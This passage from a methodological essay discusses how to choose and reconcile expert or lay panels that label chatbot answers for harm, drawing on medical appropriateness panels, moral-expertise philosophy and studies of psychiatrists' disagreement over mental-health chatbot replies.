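Agreement among the three panels on the descriptions had a weighted kappa of 0.53. The ophthalmologists and the in-person mixed panel each approved 92% of real operations, but on the full list of descriptions, the mixed panel rated about 190 inappropriate and the ophthalmologists about 12. Surgeons rarely operated on patients who fitted the disputed descriptions, so the panels' different standards had little effect on the approval rates.

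The two mixed panels, by contrast, classed similar shares of the descriptions as inappropriate, but the shares of operations they approved differed by 22 percentage points. The 1,020 operations matched only 259 of the descriptions, so disagreement on a few common descriptions could affect many patients. An auditor should therefore compare panels on a sample of the chatbot answers that raters see, because agreement on invented test cases could be much higher or lower.

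The cataract study can't show whether the postal panel differed because it worked by post or because it had different members. Washington and colleagues compared one postal panel with three in-person panels that rated the same heart procedures and hysterectomies, so they could also measure how much in-person panels differ from each other. Kappa between the two methods was 0.57 for overuse of heart procedures, 0.70 for overuse of hysterectomy and 0.76 for underuse of heart procedures. They concluded that switching to post made about as much difference as convening another panel in person. There was only one postal panel, so the higher kappa for overuse of hysterectomy could be due to chance.

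Complete reversals, where one method yielded "inappropriate" and the other "appropriate" or "necessary", were rare. They occurred in none of the heart cases and only 3 of 636 hysterectomy cases. The remaining differences involved the "uncertain" category. This is reassuring for an auditor who keeps "uncertain" as a separate result, but merging it with "harmless" to get a two-way label turns every move between "uncertain" and "harmful" into a reversal.

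### Comparing groups and judging one case

Shekelle and colleagues concluded that the method may be useful for comparing levels of appropriate care between populations, but that its criteria should not be the only basis for decisions about an individual patient's care.

The method was originally designed to compare populations. *Appropriateness in Patient Care* describes a study of 13 hospital areas in Vermont, where the number of tonsillectomies varied from 13 to 151 per 10,000 people. RAND wanted to know whether there were more unnecessary operations in areas with high rates of surgery. Its early studies found that the proportion of inappropriate procedures was not associated with the number performed. If a stricter panel had doubled the proportion judged inappropriate in every area, the comparison between areas would have come out the same.

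Absolute levels are less reliable. Shekelle (2001), in *Sensitivity and specificity of the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method to identify the overuse*, estimated that earlier studies had overstated the overuse of hysterectomy and understated the overuse of heart procedures. In a confidence audit, a stricter panel might likewise make every group of raters look ten points more overconfident without changing which group is most overconfident.

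Panels that disagree about many individuals can still pick out a meaningful group. Shekelle's 2008 editorial describes a British study by Hemingway and colleagues in which two panels wrote separate criteria for sending patients with chest pain for an angiogram. Agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.58. By one panel's criteria, 57% of the patients who needed the test didn't get it, compared with 71% by the other's. By either panel's criteria, patients who needed the test but didn't get it had more heart attacks and other serious heart problems. The study was observational, so other differences between the patients may explain part of this result.

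### What this means for scoring raters

The rater in the first section's example had an AUROC2 of 0.64 over 100 ratings. If a second panel reversed ten of the labels, the score would drop to 0.54 if the rater had been confident and right on all ten, or rise to 0.81 if the rater had been confident and wrong on all ten. Random reversals of about 10% of the labels usually have a smaller effect. They lower the score slightly on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.03 across panels. If two raters judged different answers and their scores are 0.05 apart, a new panel could easily reverse their ranking.

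For the average of 50 such raters, each judging a different set of 100 answers, the standard deviation falls to about 0.005 because the average draws on 5,000 separate labels. If all 50 judge the same 100 answers, one changed label affects every rater's score, and adding raters won't average out the change.

Sharing the same answers does help when the auditor compares two groups, such as trained and untrained raters, because a changed label affects both groups and much of its effect may cancel. It won't cancel if the panels differ on a type of answer that only one group feels confident about. If trained raters have learned to flag letters like the one to the mother with high confidence, a panel that finds such letters harmless will lower the trained raters' scores more than the untrained raters' scores.

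Scores for individual raters need more caution, especially if someone could lose work over a low score. Rahnev found metacognitive scores unreliable even with a fixed answer key, and changing the panel makes them less reliable still. Shekelle's editorial recommends treating a panel's verdict on a patient as the default, but letting a doctor depart from it by documenting a reason. An auditor could similarly show a low-scoring rater the confident judgements that the panel marked wrong, and ask for the rater's reasons before drawing a conclusion.

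### Testing a chatbot panel

An auditor can measure stability across panels by drawing up one list of eligible people, assigning them at random to two or three panels, and giving every panel the same instructions and answers. Each panel should have its own moderator and no contact with the others. The auditor then scores the raters against each panel separately. If trained raters score better under every panel, that finding doesn't depend on one particular set of panellists.

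Two studies from earlier sections come close to this design. The five retina panels in the study by Schaekermann, Hammel and colleagues agreed closely, but they graded visible signs of disease, not harm. Cecil and Freedman's medical experts and fact-checkers used different methods, so we can't separate the effect of changing the people from the effect of changing the procedure.

The shared set needs enough answers with the rarer label. If two panels agree on 90 of 100 answers, the 95% interval for their agreement is about 83% to 94%. But if the first panel called only 20 of those answers harmful and the second confirmed 12, the interval for how often the second panel repeats a "harmful" verdict is about 39% to 78%, too wide to be much use.

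A survey of the wider pool can supplement a second panel. Ayanian, Landrum and Normand (1998) report that practising doctors agreed with an expert panel on most reasons for performing coronary angiography after a heart attack. For a chatbot answer, a survey estimates the share of eligible people who would vote "harmful", and the table of panels of three and nine then gives a rough idea of how repeatable the label is. The survey should come before the panel's labels are public, so that respondents can't copy them. Chan, Brindis and colleagues did this in *Concordance of physician ratings with the appropriate use criteria for coronary revascularization*, where 85 cardiologists rated 68 descriptions before the official criteria appeared. But survey respondents haven't discussed the answers, so a survey can't show whether several panels would find the same argument persuasive.

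## Who should sit on the panel when the question is about values?

Convening a second panel from the same list shows how much a verdict depends on which people were drawn, but not whether the right people were on the list. An organiser who needs labels for retinal photographs can list eye specialists. For labels about harm, who belongs on the list depends on which part of the judgement the panel has to make.

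### Four questions inside one harm rating

Suppose a 76-year-old man with no history of heart disease tells a chatbot that his statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, makes his legs ache, and asks if he can stop taking it. The chatbot answers that stopping is a reasonable choice at his age, that his risk of a heart attack will rise slightly, and that he should mention it at his next appointment. A panellist may rate this reply with a single number, but has to answer four questions to reach it.

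| Part of the rating | Question about this answer | Who can help |
|---|---|---|
| What the answer says | Does it tell him to stop now, or to see a doctor first? | Careful readers, including people like the user |
| What is likely to follow | How much does his risk rise, and will his legs stop aching? | Cardiologists and pharmacologists |
| How bad that would be | How does a heart attack compare with years of aching legs? | People who have lived with either, and doctors who have treated both |
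| Whether the risk is acceptable | Should a chatbot support this choice before he has seen a doctor? | No profession in particular |

A cardiologist's credentials cover the second row best, though only in part. The cardiologist knows the trial results but may not know how many users act on a chatbot's answer without telling anyone. In the first row, expertise can even be a disadvantage, because a doctor may take "your next appointment" to mean next month when the user has none booked.

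Agreement on the second row doesn't settle the third. Suppose the specialists agree that if 100 such men stopped, there would be 2 extra heart attacks over five years and 60 men would be free of leg pain. A panellist who thinks one heart attack is as bad as 20 men's leg pain will count 40 units of harm against 60 of benefit, and so favour stopping. Another who accepts the same forecast but puts the figure at 40 will count 80 against 60, and so oppose it. Harm and benefit are equal when the figure is 30.

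The fourth question is also separate. Someone might think stopping does more harm than good and still say an adult may choose it, or think it does more good and still want the chatbot to ask about his heart first.

### Credentials, nomination, sampling and personal experience

Choosing panellists by credentials selects people who have completed a profession's training. This works when the question calls for that profession's knowledge, but it fails when the organiser treats a qualification as evidence of expertise outside its subject. For example, a cardiology certificate is not evidence of special insight into how a chatbot should treat an old man.

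In peer nomination, people in a field name those they trust. This can identify qualities that certificates don't record, such as good judgement in awkward cases, but it favours well-known people, and nominators may name those who think as they do. Drawing at random from the nominees, as Shekelle and colleagues did, limits favouritism by the organiser but can't bring in anyone the nominators overlooked.

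In stratified sampling, the organiser divides the eligible people into groups and draws some from each. A panel of nine drawn at random without stratification has a 39% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 10% of the population. Stratification can guarantee that group a seat, but the number of seats still matters. The table assumes that 80% of people over 75 would call the statin answer harmful, compared with 30% of younger adults, and that the nine panellists vote independently.

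| Panellists over 75 | Chance that the majority says "harmful" |
|---|---|
| 0 of 9 | 10% |
| 1 of 9 | 17% |
| 3 of 9 | 40% |
| 5 of 9 | 71% |
| 9 of 9 | 98% |

An organiser who fills seats in proportion to the population might give older people one seat, while one who thinks that those at risk should have the main say might give them five. Both rules are defensible, but the two panels would disagree about 64% of the time. Somebody therefore has to decide whose views count before sampling begins.

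Choosing panellists from the affected group gives their experience direct weight. People who have lived with statin pain know what it is like, while Rawls's competent judge has to imagine it. But Rawls also wanted judges who neither gain nor suffer from the verdict, and affected people may not meet that condition. Recruitment can also bias the result. A support group for people with drug side effects will supply different panellists from a cardiac rehabilitation class, though the chatbot's answer could affect people in both.

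### Choosing panellists by testing them

In structured expert judgement, a method used in risk analysis, experts answer questions from their own field to which the organiser already has the answers. The organiser can then give more weight to those who do well. In *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) point out that an organiser who ignores performance is assuming that apparent differences between experts are due to chance and won't last. They randomly scramble expert panels to estimate how widely performance would vary under that assumption.

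An auditor using a short test should allow for chance in the scores. Someone who would get 80% of such questions right in the long run will score from 14 to 18 on a 20-question test about 84% of the time. Two equally good candidates can easily differ by three points, so the test is better for screening out very weak candidates than for ranking the rest.

The larger limitation is that the test covers only questions with known answers. A pharmacologist who remembers every statin trial would show good knowledge for the second part of the harm rating, but the test wouldn't measure how well they judge the fourth. Adding value questions with official answers would select people who agree with whoever wrote the answer key.

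*Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003) proposes a measure of expertise that doesn't need an answer key. It argues that an expert must at least discriminate, by treating different cases differently, and be consistent, by treating similar cases alike. The measure, called the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index, divides discrimination by inconsistency. In a common version, the panellist rates each item twice, and the index is the variance between items divided by the variance between repeats, both calculated as in an analysis of variance. In this invented example, three panellists each rate three chatbot answers twice for harm, from 1 to 9.

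| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First panellist | 2, 3 | 5, 5 | 8, 7 | 37.5 |
| Second panellist | 5, 6 | 5, 4 | 6, 5 | 1.3 |
| Third panellist | 8, 7 | 5, 5 | 2, 3 | 37.5 |

The second panellist gives all the answers similar ratings and is no more consistent than the first, which is a good reason to doubt that person's ratings. But the third panellist gets the same score as the first despite reading the scale backwards. A panellist who called every long answer harmful and every short one harmless would also score very well.

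Evidence on whether CWS identifies experts is mixed. The 2003 paper reports two studies in which CWS separated experts from nonexperts. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins had qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students rate the risk in flying scenarios. CWS scores didn't differ significantly between the three groups and were unrelated to flight experience. An auditor can reasonably treat a low CWS as a warning, but a high one doesn't show that a panellist is judging harm well.

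### How the mix of doctors changed heart ratings

Medical panels offer the clearest evidence that a panel's membership changes its verdicts. In *Effect of Specialty and Nationality on Panel Judgments*, Bernstein, Lazaro and colleagues (2001) convened 13 heart surgeons and cardiologists from five European countries to rate angioplasty and bypass surgery on a scale from 1 to 9 for 842 patient descriptions. Surgeons perform bypass operations, and cardiologists perform angioplasty.

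Each specialty rated its own procedure more favourably than the other specialty did. Surgeons rated angioplasty lower than cardiologists did, by 0.64 points for heart attacks and 1.22 points for chronic stable angina (predictable chest pain on exertion), and rated bypass surgery 0.59 to 0.69 points higher. For chronic stable angina, the surgeons' preference for bypass over angioplasty was about 1.8 points stronger than the cardiologists'. Because the verdict changes between 6 and 7 on the rating scale, a gap that size could easily change which treatment a panel approves.

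Either self-interest or experience would explain the pattern. Surgeons may see more patients whose angioplasty failed, and cardiologists more patients who avoided surgery because of it. We can't tell from the ratings which group was closer to the truth. Bernstein and colleagues recommend mixed panels because they represent more divergent views. That is sensible, but a mixed panel's median still depends on how many seats each specialty gets.

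Nationality made less difference. Spanish panellists gave higher ratings to angioplasty for three of the four conditions but not to bypass surgery, and no pattern appeared for the other countries. But with 13 panellists from five countries, one unusual panellist could create or hide a national difference. The researchers wanted confirmation before anyone replaced national panels with multinational ones.

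Even within one panel, some members may tend to score higher than others, and members may disagree about how much particular factors matter. Landrum, McNeil and Silva (1999) found both differences among nine experts from several specialties who rated coronary angiography for 890 descriptions of heart attack patients, although the ratings were substantially reliable overall. An auditor could correct for a general tendency to score high by subtracting each panellist's average. That would be a mistake if the strict panellists are right that most of the answers are harmful, and it wouldn't resolve disagreements about how much a factor such as a user's age should count.

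Ayanian and colleagues asked 1,058 practising doctors and nine experts to rate angiography after a heart attack in 20 common situations. The two groups' medians were within one point of each other in 17 of them, but the experts gave lower ratings for older patients, and the practising doctors did not. The experts may have known more about the risks to older patients, or may have valued the likely benefit less. An auditor who saw only the overall agreement would miss this disagreement about older patients.

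Ratings also varied with where doctors worked. For uncomplicated cases, doctors at hospitals that offered angioplasty and bypass surgery rated angiography as more appropriate than doctors elsewhere did. Doctors employed by health maintenance organisations, American insurers that also organise their members' care, rated it as less appropriate. These differences are a reason not to recruit a whole chatbot panel from one hospital, and certainly not from the company that built the chatbot.

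The survey of 85 cardiologists by Chan and colleagues shows how a group can match an official panel while its members don't. The group's median put 84% of the 68 patient descriptions in the same category as the panel:

| Official panel's verdict | Descriptions | Same verdict from the 85 cardiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | 36 | 34 (94%) |
| Uncertain | 22 | 16 (73%) |
| Inappropriate | 10 | 7 (70%) |

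Individually, the cardiologists' agreement with the panel ranged from a weighted kappa of 0.05, barely above chance, to 0.76. The median cancels out much of what is peculiar to each doctor. The group also often failed the study's test of internal agreement, on 16 of the 36 descriptions that the panel called appropriate and 7 of the 10 it called inappropriate. (The abstract defines this "nonagreement" as fewer than 25% of ratings outside the group's category, presumably a slip for more than 25%.)

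A rater in a confidence audit is like one of these cardiologists. Even if a panel agrees well with the profession as a whole, a competent individual may not agree with the panel. If a doctor with a kappa of 0.05 confidently rated the same cases, the audit would record many confident errors, although some might reflect a defensible difference in practice.

### Experts and lay people judging AI answers

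An AI evaluation can recruit experts when the question involves values. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), evaluates how chatbots affect their users. It recruited 19 outside reviewers from fields such as psychology, communication and human–AI interaction, who reported expertise in areas including social relationships, mental well-being, learning and autonomy. They judged whether chatbots in simulated conversations had behaved as specified, for example by helping a learner without doing the work for them.

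On four criteria, four or five reviewers judged the same conversations. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.121 to 0.538 and exact agreement between pairs from 44.4% to 73.3%. Agreement was lowest on support for learning, perhaps because knowing the research on learning doesn't tell a reviewer exactly how much help is too much. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues suggest that some criteria may be inherently contentious. The overlap was too small to show whether, for example, psychologists judged differently from communication researchers.

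The reviewers also checked the questions. In 33 assessments of the benchmark's criteria, they found the example conversations an adequate test in 20, were unsure in 10 and found them inadequate in 3. An auditor could ask experts for this kind of check before anyone votes on a label, without giving them the final say on values.

Professional training doesn't guarantee better factual checking either. In Cecil and Freedman's study, AI researchers found a larger share of the errors than medical experts did, but the two groups worked under different conditions, so the result doesn't cleanly compare expert and lay ability.

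For a cleaner comparison, an auditor could have 50 clinicians and 50 lay people rate the same answers on each of the four questions, then show the lay group the clinicians' forecasts and ask again. If the groups' verdicts on the statin answer converge, missing information probably explained part of the difference, though some lay people may have deferred to the clinicians. If the groups now make the same forecasts but still reach different verdicts, they are probably weighing the outcomes differently. The same design works for age groups or countries if the auditor recruits enough people from each. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues warn that criteria proposed by one group may not hold across cultures and ways of life.

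### Are some people better judges of right and wrong?

If moral expertise exists, an auditor could appoint moral experts for the fourth question just as they appoint cardiologists for the second. In the mid-twentieth century, prominent British philosophers thought their subject gave them no such expertise. C. D. Broad wrote that moral philosophers have no special information about right and wrong that the general public lacks. A. J. Ayer held that moral theories are analyses of what people are doing when they make moral judgements, not guides to which judgements to make.

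*Moral Experts* (Singer, 1972) argues that wanting to do right isn't enough when values conflict, as when a wealthy man overpays you and you must choose between telling him and giving the money to famine relief. To decide well, a person has to gather facts, select the relevant ones, combine them with a moral position and guard against their own bias. Singer concludes that someone who knows moral concepts and arguments, and has plenty of time, should reach a sound conclusion more often than someone who doesn't.

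Much of this argument supports improving panellists' working conditions as much as it supports choosing philosophers, since an organiser can give any panellist time, facts and a reason to watch for bias. The philosophers' remaining advantage is their familiarity with moral argument. In the later *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism* (Singer, 2015), Singer describes much of his own work as showing people that their beliefs conflict. Most people would condemn someone who let a child drown to save an expensive pair of shoes, but not someone who fails to save a distant child's life at a similar cost. A person who accepts that these judgements conflict still has to choose which one to give up.

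A philosopher could do the same for a panel by pointing out conflicts between its verdicts, such as those on the statin answer and the three-day fast, and leaving the panellists to resolve them. The philosopher doesn't need extra votes to do this. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that philosophers' own verdicts shift with the order of the cases, which is another reason not to give them extra votes.

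*Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts* (Archard, 2011) argues that moral philosophers aren't moral experts because modern moral philosophy treats even a developed theory as ultimately anchored in common-sense morality, which ordinary people already command and use. Archard rejects four common arguments against moral expertise: that philosophers disagree too much, that nobody can clearly identify the experts, that morality isn't objective, and that ordinary people don't follow experts' advice. He accepts that philosophers might have a limited expertise in developing common-sense precepts into a full set of judgements, but thinks that autonomy and democracy give philosophers reasons not to want other people's deference. *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts! A Reply to David Archard* (Gordon, 2014) claims to refute the argument from common-sense morality.

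Part of the dispute depends on what an expert is supposed to be good at. Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, takes three possibilities from the philosopher Julia Driver: judging cases correctly, acting well, and understanding the nature of morality. Someone can be good at one without being good at the others, just as a fluent speaker of a language need not be a grammarian or a poet. A reference panel needs people who judge cases correctly, but a philosophy degree is better evidence that someone understands moral theory. Cholbi thinks the two are closely connected, because a moral expert must know the correct or best moral theory. An organiser who accepted this would have to decide which theory is correct before choosing the panel.

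The philosopher Sarah McGrath accepts that moral experts could exist but doubts that anyone can identify them. In *Sarah McGrath*, an interview with Pierson and Gibert, she says that deferring to others on moral questions is no more problematic in principle than deferring to a physicist, but that it is hard to know whom to defer to. According to Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, her reasons are that there is no independent and uncontroversial check on who gets moral questions right, and that philosophers have studied these questions for a long time without their opinions converging.

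Her first reason applies directly to a confidence audit. The auditor needs a panel because there is no answer key, and without a key the auditor can't test who deserves a place on the panel.

Sherman objects that treating everyone's moral judgement as equally credible would require people to give up a minority view whenever a large majority disagreed. He also notes that McGrath grants that opponents of slavery had good reason to distrust the judgement of people with money in the slave trade. Organisers may be unable to pick out the best moral judges, but they can use similar reasons to exclude people with a financial interest in the verdict, and to correct or exclude those who rely on plainly false claims. McGrath's doubt still leaves organisers without a way to rank the people who remain.

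### Experts on the facts, a broader panel on the risk

A natural compromise is for specialists to forecast the likely effects of a chatbot's answer, and for a broader panel, including people like the user, to judge how bad those effects would be and whether the risk is acceptable. McGrath's *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) offers some support for this division. She asks why it seems odd to adopt someone else's moral view wholesale if there are moral facts that some people know better than others.

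*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* contrasts two cases of deference. Nothing seems wrong when John wants to give to the charity that saves the most lives and asks a friend in the field which one that is. It does seem wrong when he slaps a colleague and his only defence is that his friend said it was permissible. The paper explains the difference by arguing that people who know the same facts and reason equally well are peers, and that nobody should entirely replace their own judgement with a peer's. On this view, if the broader panel has the specialists' forecasts and its members are as thoughtful and unbiased as the specialists, it has no reason to adopt the specialists' verdict as well.

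Under this compromise, the broader panel's verdict still depends on the specialists' forecast. Suppose nine panellists each say how many men's leg pain would be as bad as one heart attack, and their answers are 8, 12, 14, 18, 22, 25, 35, 40 and 60. If the specialists forecast 2 extra heart attacks and 60 men free of pain for every 100 who stop the statin, stopping does more harm than good by the values of anyone whose answer is above 30. Only three answers are that high, so the majority finds stopping beneficial on balance. If the forecast were 3 extra heart attacks, the threshold would drop to 20, and five panellists would find stopping harmful even though their values hadn't changed.

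Specialists also make value judgements when they choose what to forecast. If they report deaths and heart attacks but not whether the man can still walk to the shops, the broader panel will probably give walking too little weight. The broader panel should see the list of outcomes before the specialists make their forecasts, and be able to add to it. Specialists should give their forecasts as numbers with a range, because a specialist who calls a risk "slight" has already begun to judge whether it is acceptable.

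An auditor can test how far the compromise works by asking two separate groups of specialists for forecasts, randomly splitting the broader panel in half, and giving each half a different group's forecasts. If the halves disagree on many more answers than they would with identical forecasts, the acceptability labels depend heavily on which specialists the auditor hired.

Separate labels also make the audit more informative. A nurse working as a rater might be very sure, and right, about the effect of stopping a statin, but much less sure whether a chatbot should support the decision. The auditor can score the first judgement against the specialists' forecast and the second against the broader panel's verdict. The raters' form needs separate questions for the two judgements before rating begins, because the auditor can't recover two confidence ratings from one number.

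## What should an audit do when the experts stay divided?

Panellists who make the same forecast can still disagree about whether a chatbot's answer was acceptable. The auditor then has conflicting verdicts but needs a single one for scoring. The best way to handle this depends partly on why the experts disagree, and the most detailed evidence on that comes from psychiatry.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot answers

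For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, the researchers wrote messages from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, hallucinations or heavy drinking. They varied how severe the symptoms were and how openly the user described them. Four chatbots each answered 90 messages. During a 90-minute session, three psychiatrists discussed their differences on practice answers. They then rated all 360 answers on eight factors from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which chatbot had written which answer.

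The table gives the intraclass correlation for one psychiatrist's ratings and for the average of all three, with Krippendorff's alpha alongside.

| Factor | One psychiatrist | Average of three | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
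| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Practical steps and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

Researchers commonly treat an intraclass correlation below 0.40 as poor, and every figure for a single psychiatrist is below that. A negative alpha means the psychiatrists agreed less often than they would by chance.

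The low intraclass correlations for harm may overstate the experts' disagreement, because this statistic falls when the answers being rated are much alike. One psychiatrist's average ratings for severity and likelihood of harm were 4.73 and 4.78 out of 5, which leaves little room for differences between answers.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations, with a mean absolute deviation of 0.602 scale points, followed by answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts (0.598), self-harm (0.566) and delusions (0.564). They disagreed least about answers on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), at 0.461. The gap between suicide and ADHD is probably real (95% interval 0.02 to 0.26), but it is only about a seventh of a scale point, and the psychiatrists disagreed a good deal on every topic.

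### Three clinical frameworks

The researchers then interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes and found three different ideas of what a good answer has to do.

| Main concern | Mean rating | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding direct harm | 4.19 | The answer could endanger the user |
| Keeping the user engaged | 3.76 | The answer is safe but so cold that the user closes the chat |
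| Cultural context | 3.64 | The answer takes one culture for granted, or doesn't make the limits of AI clear |

The psychiatrists disagreed most clearly about boundaries. The culturally focused psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, and explained in the interview that an answer deserved a high grade only if it explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI. The safety-first psychiatrist was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The culturally focused psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that the safety-first psychiatrist rated 4.

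This looks like framework disagreement, since both psychiatrists could see whether the reminder was there and differed over whether it was necessary. But the rating scale probably made the disagreement worse. A 2 meant the answer had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment, while a 4 meant it stated the chatbot's role clearly and recommended professional care. An answer that recommended a doctor without mentioning AI fitted neither description.

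Some of the disagreement may also have come from missing information. The engagement-focused psychiatrist pointed out that raters have to imagine who receives the answer, and may imagine different people. An auditor can remove that source of disagreement by describing the user to them.

The paper's interpretation of the harm ratings is doubtful. It says the culturally focused psychiatrist, whose harm ratings of 4.73 and 4.78 were the highest of the three, saw the most potential for harm, but a 5 in the printed rubric means "no foreseeable harm". If the psychiatrists followed the rubric, the one who judged quality most strictly saw the least potential for harm, which weakens the case that a single outlook explains all of that psychiatrist's ratings.

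The study has other limits. Each framework had only one psychiatrist, so we can't separate the framework from the person. All three trained in the United States. Each rated every answer only once, so the researchers couldn't measure how often a psychiatrist would have changed a rating for no reason. People can also give a tidy explanation in an interview for ratings they made less systematically.

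The psychiatrists never discussed their disputed ratings, which is the most important limitation for a reference panel. The researchers doubt that adjudication would have helped. They argue that the calibration session had already dealt with misunderstandings, that agreement would have required someone to abandon a clinical philosophy, and that adjudication assumes a correct answer exists. As one psychiatrist said, "There's no blood test for a good response." These are good reasons to expect some disputes to remain after discussion, but they don't show how many would. In the calibration session, the psychiatrists practised on a few answers in advance, whereas the sleep and retina panels settled many of their differences by going back over the disputed cases.

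*Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that the researchers later polled over 100 psychiatrists at a conference, who split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness. The poll makes it less likely that the original three were an odd combination, although a conference audience isn't a random sample. It also suggests that adding panellists won't remove the underlying split, even though it makes an average more reliable.

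### Two studies that reached agreement

Other researchers have reported much better agreement on similar material. Spring Health, an American mental health company, developed VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians apply the test's rubric to 90 simulated conversations, with three of them rating each conversation.

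The rubric has five dimensions, including whether the chatbot checks for suicidal thoughts and whether it guides the user to human help. For each dimension, the clinicians answered narrow questions that led to a rating of "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm", "high potential for harm" or "not relevant". Alpha was 0.77, with a 95% interval of 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.147 for all the psychiatrists' ratings together.

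The rubric can't explain all of that difference. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, trained together on the rubric and received feedback after every 30 conversations. The psychiatrists had a short training session, but no common employer and no such feedback. Bentley and colleagues, who also work for the company and hold shares in it, acknowledge that a common employer and intensive training may have raised agreement.

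Serious disagreements also remained. The three clinicians were unanimous on 336 of 450 verdicts, split two to one on 113 and gave three different ratings on one. That makes 229 pairs of conflicting ratings. The most common conflict, in 63 pairs, was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". A single answer on the form could move a rating from one extreme to the other.

The other study concerns users with psychosis. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) consulted psychologists and psychiatrists to write seven yes-or-no criteria, then reworded those with poor rater agreement in a trial. Two raters without clinical training applied the criteria to 64 chatbot answers, making 448 judgements each, with a kappa of 0.80. They then reviewed their disagreements together and chose a joint verdict for each, so the set of reference labels was complete.

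### Does a narrow rubric find agreement or impose it?

Experts who disagree on a broad question can still agree on narrower ones. The safety-first and culturally focused psychiatrists would probably have agreed on whether an answer mentioned that it came from an AI and whether it recommended professional help. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) reports that breaking the rubric into a sequence of mostly yes-or-no questions made clinicians more consistent with each other.

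But someone still has to decide how to score each yes or no. In the Spring Health rubric, a chatbot that never reminds the user of its AI status is rated "suboptimal but low potential for harm". The psychiatrists were divided on this issue, but the company's clinicians didn't have to resolve it because the people who wrote the rubric already had.

The rule about checking for suicidal thoughts had a larger effect. On that dimension, 144 of the clinicians' 270 ratings were "high potential for harm" because the chatbot hadn't established whether the user was suicidal or in danger. The clinicians judged only whether the chatbot had asked, because the rubric already defined how harmful it was not to ask. A clinician who thought a warm reply with a crisis number was good enough had no way to record that opinion.

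The psychosis criteria contain similar decisions. They count it as a fault if the chatbot validates or challenges a delusion, gives any advice beyond a referral or encourages the user to keep talking. The engagement-focused psychiatrist might well object to the last two. The rule against challenging delusions is also disputable, since Reese and colleagues themselves cite guidance that clinicians should encourage patients to re-evaluate their beliefs. Two people with no clinical training can apply the rules consistently without having a view on any of this, so a kappa of 0.80 shows that the wording is clear but doesn't show whether clinicians would accept the verdicts.

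Revising criteria until people agree on them can also favour the faults that are easiest to see. When three AI judges voted on the same answers, their majority matched the human labels almost perfectly on whether a referral was missing (kappa 0.97) but poorly on whether the chatbot had embellished a delusion (0.34). A developer who kept only the reliable questions would drop the one about embellishment, even though embellishing a delusion may be more dangerous than omitting a referral.

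So these rubrics probably both find agreement about what an answer contains and impose agreement about how much it matters. Belli and colleagues accept that choosing what to measure is never neutral, and the company invited comments for 60 days from clinicians, people with lived experience and others. Consultation gives more people a say in the rules, but it doesn't show how many clinicians would reach the same verdicts without those rules.

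An auditor could test this by asking clinicians from outside the company to give each of 100 answers an overall verdict, then apply the rubric, then say whether they accept its result. Suppose they apply the rubric consistently but reject the result for 20 answers. The labels on those 20 come from the rubric, not from the clinicians' own judgment. The auditor could still use all 100 labels to test whether raters are more confident when they apply the rubric correctly. But the auditor should use only the other 80 to test whether raters are more confident when clinicians would say they are right.

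### Dropping the answer, keeping the majority or recording "no label"

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that everyone would be better off without them. The chatbot replies kindly and gives a crisis number, but doesn't ask whether the user is thinking of suicide. Six of nine psychiatrists call the reply harmful, three call it harmless, and discussion changes nobody's mind.

In a hypothetical audit of 100 answers, the panel is unanimous on 70 and splits 6–3 on the other 30. Two raters agree with the majority on all 100. The confident rater is always 95% sure. The cautious rater is 95% sure on the unanimous answers and 65% sure on the split ones. Most people would say the cautious rater's confidence is more informative.

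If the auditor **drops the split answers**, they can no longer tell the two raters apart, because the raters differ only on those answers. If a panel's disputes followed the pattern in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, dropping the split answers would also remove more of the dangerous cases than of the routine ones.

If the auditor **keeps the majority label**, both raters count as right every time, and the cautious one looks underconfident. The Spring Health study used majority labels to test its AI judge, so a quarter of its reference verdicts rested on a two-to-one vote. Such a label omits the dissent, though the outvoted clinician may have seen serious danger in an answer the others thought exemplary.

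Averaging the ratings is no better. When the safety-first psychiatrist rated an answer 4 for boundaries and the culturally focused one rated it 2, the average was 3. On their scale, a 3 means the answer has a partial disclaimer but is still slightly too directive, which neither psychiatrist had said.

If the auditor **records "no label"**, the answer counts as neither right nor wrong but stays in the report. The auditor can then compare raters' confidence on labelled and unlabelled answers. The confident rater averages 95% on both, while the cautious rater averages 95% on labelled answers and 65% on unlabelled ones. This difference shows that the cautious rater notices contested cases, but not that that rater is less sure when wrong. A rater with a consistent view about suicide questions may also have good reason to be sure when experts are split.

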